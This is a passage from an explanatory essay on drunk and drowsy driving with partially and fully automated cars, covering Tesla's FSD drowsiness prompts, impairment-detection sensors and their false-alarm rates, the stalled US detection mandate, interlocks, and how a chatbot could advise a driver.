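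The law is less settled for a driverless car that the drunk person owns. Many American drink-driving laws cover someone who is in control of a car without driving it, so a prosecutor could argue that an owner who can grab the wheel is in control. Her lawyer could reply that she was a passenger, especially if the car locked its controls. The Texas article raises a similar question about Tesla's Summon function, which brings a parked car to its owner. If a drunk owner summons her car across a car park so that a sober friend can drive it home, it is unclear whether she has driven it.

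In Britain, whether a drunk owner could legally let her own car drive her home seems to depend on which feature is on. The same car could have one feature that needs a user-in-charge and another that doesn't, so she would need to know which she had switched on. A licensed operator would also have to oversee the driverless trip.

### When the car suggests its own assistance

Reports in September 2025 described Tesla messages that recommended Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system, to drivers who might be falling asleep. MobileSyrup's *New Tesla notification suggests drowsy drivers use Full Self-Driving* quotes two of them: "Lane drift detected. Let FSD assist so you can stay focused" and "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD".

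A hacker known as Green found the change in a software update's code, according to a Reddit post reproduced by CleanTechnica (2025). The code alone doesn't prove that drivers saw the messages. WIRED, which reported them, could not find one of them on a car's screen, although MobileSyrup says owners have posted other versions in use.

The reports led NHTSA to question Tesla. Tanya Topka, who directs the agency's defects office, wrote that the function promoted the system to drowsy or otherwise impaired drivers, while Tesla's manuals required drivers to be attentive at all times. She also warned that it could encourage overreliance by implying that the car could drive safely without constant supervision.

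Tesla's own manual gives drowsy drivers different advice. According to *Driver Drowsiness Warning*, a car that detects drowsiness tells the driver to take a break. This warning works only above 65 km/h, after at least ten minutes of driving, and when the self-driving system is off. A drowsy driver who switched on Full Self-Driving would therefore also switch off the warning.

She would still have the system's own attention checks. Tesla uses the cabin camera to detect inattentive drivers and can lock them out of Full Self-Driving if they ignore repeated alerts. But owners have found ways round the camera, such as wearing sunglasses or, according to Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos*, draping a folded banknote over it. NBC News collected the videos, which appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas. Some may be staged, and nobody can tell from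 them how common sleeping is, but they suggest that the checks don't always keep people awake.

The best argument for the messages is that many drowsy drivers won't stop, whatever warning they get. In the Iowa simulator, people usually drove past the rest area even when they felt sleepiest. Switching on assistance takes no time, so a drowsy driver may be more willing to do that than to stop, and the car might then stay in its lane if she nods off.

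The value of the advice depends on how many people follow it and how well they supervise the system. Suppose 100 drowsy drivers each have a crash rate of 4 per million miles. Resting lowers the rate to 1, while assistance lowers it to 2 if the drivers miss 2% of dangerous situations and raises it to 5 if they miss 5%, as in the earlier model. The numbers of people who follow each message are invented.

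| Message | What the 100 drivers do | Average crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | All drive on unaided | 4.0 |
| "Take a break" | 10 rest, 90 drive on | 3.7 |
| "Use the assistance", 2% missed | 60 switch it on, 40 drive on | 2.8 |
| "Use the assistance", 5% missed | 60 switch it on, 40 drive on | 4.6 |

In the third row, advising drowsy drivers to use assistance prevents more crashes than advising them to take a break, even though safety experts dislike the first message and would approve of the second. The "take a break" message would have to persuade 40 of the 100 drivers to rest to prevent as many crashes. In the fourth row, however, the advice to use assistance is popular but does more harm than giving no advice. Carmakers would therefore need to measure how well drowsy people supervise the system before recommending it to them. Supervision may also get worse during a trip, since monotonous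 automated driving can make people sleepier.

Writing for IIHS in *Waking up to the risks of drowsy driving*, Weast (2025) argues that drowsy drivers shouldn't use partial automation as a crutch. Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi takes a narrower position. In a letter quoted in his office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), he accepts that offering assistance to an alert driver after a brief drift is different from offering it to someone the car has identified as drowsy.

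That line is hard to draw in practice, because drifting is one of the signs of drowsiness. When Tesla introduced its drowsiness warning, Morris (2023) reported that it used yawns, rapid blinks and how the driver was handling the car. Drifting can also trigger a false alarm. One owner mentioned by MobileSyrup thought a change of road surface had set off the message.

A compromise would be to recommend assistance only as far as the next safe place to stop. The driver would have some help with steering for the few miles before she can rest, and less time to become drowsier while supervising the system.

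### How a car could detect impairment

In-car systems can test for alcohol directly or estimate impairment from the driver's behaviour. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, describes sensors that measure alcohol in the breath or through the skin of a finger. Other systems use cameras to track the driver's eyes and face, or use data from the car to detect weaving.

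An alcohol sensor measures a clear quantity, but it can't detect tiredness, cannabis or poor night vision. Cameras could in principle detect several kinds of impairment, but they have to distinguish impairment from normal differences between people. Most camera systems on sale check for drowsiness, distraction or sudden illness, not drunkenness.

As of February 2026, no production car could detect whether a driver's BAC was 0.08% or more without the driver doing anything. NHTSA says the error rate around the legal limit is "unacceptably high", but doesn't give a figure. Errors are hardest to avoid there because a sensor that is off by only 0.01 points can classify a driver at 0.075% as over the limit. Those errors matter less for safety than missing a driver at 0.15%, whose crash risk is about three times as high as at 0.08%. A system that prevented the car from starting only at 0.10% or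 above would inconvenience fewer legal drivers and could still stop the most dangerous drunk drivers.

Automation makes impairment harder to detect. When the car is steering itself, weaving reveals little about the driver, so the system has to rely more on the driver's eyes. Tivesten, Broo and Ljung Aust (2023), in *The influence of alcohol and automation on drivers' visual behavior*, tested this with 26 Volvo employees on a Swedish test track. Each person drove sober and then with a BAC of about 0.1%. Ten drove manually, eight supervised a Level 2 system, and eight used the same system set up to imitate a car that didn't need watching. While driving, they also did tasks on the central screen, such as tuning the radio and dialling a phone number.

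When drunk, people looked away from the road for longer during these tasks, whichever way the car was driven. When they drove manually without a task, almost a third fixed their gaze on the road ahead more than when sober. A detector that relied on that sign alone would miss more than two-thirds of the drunk drivers.

Even sober people looked away for much longer when they thought the car didn't need watching. A camera that treated long glances as a sign of drunkenness would therefore raise many false alarms unless it accounted for what the car was doing. The researchers conclude that it must also account for whether the driver is busy with another task.

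Everyone in the experiment drove sober first, which probably made the effect of alcohol look slightly stronger or weaker than it really is. By the second drive, people had practised the tasks but had also had a longer day. The 50 km/h speed limit and the safety driver beside them may also have made them more relaxed about looking away.

Detectors might work better if they were adapted to each driver's normal behaviour. Anna Anund, a Swedish researcher quoted in *Fit to drive?* (Photopoulos, 2019), recommends this, for example by using the driver's state at the start of a trip as a reference. But she also says that many people are already unfit when they set off. If a driver has slept six hours a night for two weeks, the system might record her slow reactions and drooping eyelids as normal, and so miss her impairment just as she does.

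### False alarms when most drivers are sober

NHTSA warns that even a system that detects drunk drivers with 99.9% accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of mistakes a year. The total could be higher based on the agency's own figures. Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year, including an estimated 127 million by drunk drivers. If the system wrongly flagged one sober trip in 1,000, it would raise about 227 million false alarms. NHTSA's estimate may be lower because only new cars would have the technology at first.

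On these figures, only about one trip in 1,800 involves a drunk driver, so even a system that rarely mistakes sober drivers for drunk ones can give more false alarms than correct ones. The table assumes that every car has the system and that it detects 99.9% of drunk trips.

| Sober trips wrongly flagged | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 billion | 5% |
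| 1 in 1,000 | 227 million | 36% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23 million | 85% |

If the system gave a false alarm on one trip in 1,000, someone who made 1,000 trips a year would get about one false alarm a year. Most flagged drivers would be sober, although the system would miss only 127,000 drunk trips.

However, 127 million drunk trips is probably too low. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes that involved a driver with a BAC of 0.08% or more, which would be one death for roughly every 10,000 drunk trips. About 29,000 people died in other crashes, or one for every 7.8 million other trips. Drunk trips would then be more than 700 times as deadly as other trips, but the crash studies suggest a ratio of perhaps 63 for drivers over the limit. A ratio of 63 would imply about 1.5 billion drunk trips a year, and 87% of the alarms in the middle row would be correct. This estimate is crude, partly because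 drunk and sober trips differ in length, but it shows how much the case against the technology depends on the number of drunk trips, which is poorly known.

The acceptable error rate also depends on what a mistake costs. If each false alarm forced a sober person to pay $20 for a taxi, 227 million false alarms would cost about $4.5 billion. NHTSA values the deaths that alcohol caused on American roads in 2023 at about $165 billion. Leaving aside installation costs, the system would then be worth having if it prevented 3% of those deaths. With one false alarm in 100 trips, the taxis would cost $45 billion, and the system would have to prevent more than a quarter of the deaths.

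When an impairment detection system stops someone from driving, the harm can be greater than the price of a taxi, because the person may be stranded in the snow or unable to get a sick child to hospital. Sober people would also bear most of the inconvenience, and they might find ways to disable the system. In WSLS's *Federal law could require impaired driver detection technology in new vehicles* (2026), Naomi Dunn of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute says public trust is essential for a technology that may determine whether someone can drive.

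A second test could prevent many false refusals. When the passive sensor flagged a driver, the car could prompt her to take a breathalyser test and refuse to start only if she failed. If the second test wrongly failed one sober person in 1,000, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first sensor's, 227 million false alarms would lead to only 227,000 refusals. But the breathalyser wouldn't detect tiredness, so it would pass a sober driver who was about to fall asleep.

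### The stalled American rule

In 2021, Congress ordered NHTSA to set a standard requiring new passenger cars to passively detect impaired driving or an illegal blood alcohol level, and then prevent or limit driving. The final rule was due in November 2024, although the law allows an extension of up to three years. NHTSA asked for comments in January 2024 and received more than 3,000, but it hadn't proposed a rule by 24 October 2026, according to The Blaze's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026).

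The law doesn't give the government a way to turn cars off remotely, as even The Blaze, which is critical of the requirement, points out. Opponents' term for it, a government "kill switch", is therefore misleading. The more serious objection is that the system may wrongly detect impairment. The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers* describes Congressman Thomas Massie's example of a mother who swerves to avoid a pet in a snowstorm and whom her car's system then classifies as impaired.

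The House of Representatives rejected his attempt to remove the law's funding by 268 votes to 164 in January 2026. In May, another congressman proposed repealing the requirement altogether, in *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri* (2026). IIHS plans to add features that address impaired driving and other risky behaviour to the criteria for its top safety award by 2030. This could encourage carmakers to install these features without a mandate.

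The European Union's rules are less technically demanding. Since July 2024, they have required new cars to have a drowsiness warning and to be easy to fit with an alcohol interlock, but carmakers don't have to install the interlock. False alarms matter less for a drowsiness warning than for a system that stops people driving, because a sober, alert driver can ignore the warning.

### Warn, refuse to start or stop?

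A warning is most useful to a driver who doesn't know she is impaired. It may do little for someone who already feels exhausted and has decided to drive home anyway. Drivers seem willing to put up with warnings. In an IIHS survey that Weast describes, nine out of ten people whose Subarus had a camera-based drowsiness and distraction system said they used it most or all of the time. Most also felt it made driving safer, but their impression isn't evidence that it prevented crashes.

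Preventing the car from starting is a stronger measure and, for alcohol, comes at the safest moment, because the car isn't moving. NHTSA thinks it would probably work. But it can't help with a driver who becomes drowsy two hours into a trip, or one whose blood alcohol level is still rising when she sets off.

Once the car is moving, every response to an unfit driver carries some risk. NHTSA warns that stopping in a lane may have serious unintended consequences. A car that does so, as the Florida woman's Tesla did, could protect a sleeping driver from one crash but then be hit by another vehicle, as the stationary cars in the BlueCruise crashes were.

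It would be safer for the car to slow down with its hazard lights on and pull onto the hard shoulder. Photopoulos describes a European project that aimed to have a motorcycle do this if its rider fainted. A car would have to change lanes safely and find somewhere to stop without its driver's help, which many Level 2 systems cannot do. Electrek argues that a Tesla that detects a driver nodding off should pull over rather than suggest Full Self-Driving. That would be better if the car could do it reliably, but a false alarm would make the car pull over when its driver was alert.

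A Level 3 car has a further problem because it normally responds to trouble by giving control back to the driver. Anund's project tried to prevent the car from handing over to an unfit driver. If it cannot hand over, the car has to stop safely by itself, and the more often this happens, the more it needs the abilities of a Level 4 car.

The right response depends on how strong the evidence of impairment is and when the car detects it. A weak sign of drowsiness might justify a warning, while a failed breath test before the trip could justify preventing the car from starting. If the car can drive itself without supervision, it should let a drunk person ride as a passenger, because refusing might lead them to choose a more dangerous way home.

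### Deciding before the first drink

An ignition interlock prevents the engine from starting until the driver passes a breath test, so a driver who has been drinking doesn't get to decide whether she is fit to drive. According to Photopoulos, drivers are 28% to 65% less likely to reoffend while an interlock is installed, but the risk rises again once it is removed. This suggests that interlocks keep people from driving drunk without teaching them to judge their own fitness. Other studies Photopoulos cites found interlocks 40% to 95% more effective at preventing reoffending than fines or losing a licence.

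Those results come from people caught drink-driving, who may respond differently from drivers who choose to fit an interlock. Makers can also exaggerate the benefits. The head of a company developing an interlock told Photopoulos that the devices could save more than 25,000 lives. Roughly that many people died on Europe's roads each year from all causes, and only about a quarter of those deaths involved alcohol.

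A personal breathalyser is a better guide for the woman at the party than her feelings, but only if she uses it carefully. Tivesten and colleagues had people wait 15 minutes after their last drink and rinse their mouths before driving, because leftover alcohol in the mouth could affect the reading. One person's level fell by 0.041 points between the tests before and after the drunk drive, while another's rose by 0.013. A driver who measured 0.07% in the car park could therefore be over the American limit before she got home.

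Counting drinks is less reliable. In the same experiment, the same dose of vodka relative to body weight produced BACs from 0.067% to 0.139%, which correspond to relative risks of about 3 to 10 on the Virginia Beach curve. A two-drink limit would keep most people well below those levels, but with a rule of not drinking at all before driving, people don't have to count and can't gradually raise their limit during the evening.

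Drivers could guard against tiredness by setting a limit on hours awake. The woman at the party could decide at breakfast not to drive after 11 pm, when she would have been awake for 17 hours. Researchers compare that with a BAC of 0.05%, and research that Weast cites equates 24 hours awake with 0.10%. But the limit would miss someone who had slept six hours a night for two weeks, so she would also need a rule about recent sleep.

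Paying for a ride in advance can also make it less important for a driver to judge her own fitness correctly. In the earlier example, the driver would pay $5 for a driverless taxi at midnight only if she believed she was more than three times as dangerous as when sober and rested. If she has already paid and can't get a refund, the taxi costs her nothing more. She would then take it even if she felt completely sober, because its crash rate in that example is half that of a sober driver. If she could get a refund, she would again have to decide at midnight whether the ride was worth $5, when she is least able to judge her fitness.

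Paying in advance means she loses $5 if she doesn't drink or a friend offers her a lift. It also won't work if her car is outside and she wants it at home in the morning. Leaving the car at home removes the temptation to drive it back.

### Asking an AI assistant

A driver could also ask a chatbot or her car's voice assistant whether she is fit to drive. If she says only that she has had a few drinks and feels fine, it has to rely mostly on her own feeling, which may be wrong. It should ask how much she has drunk, when she stopped, how long she has been awake and how she has slept recently. It should also ask which system her car has, because the answer to "Can I let the car drive?" is different for a driverless taxi than for Level 2 assistance.

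Researchers could test assistants by giving them the same facts in different words. In one version, the user would sound worried, and in another she would insist that she was fine and press for permission to drive. A good assistant would give both users the same advice. Researchers should then repeat the test with people who had drunk alcohol or a placebo, because sound advice helps only if a drunk person follows it.
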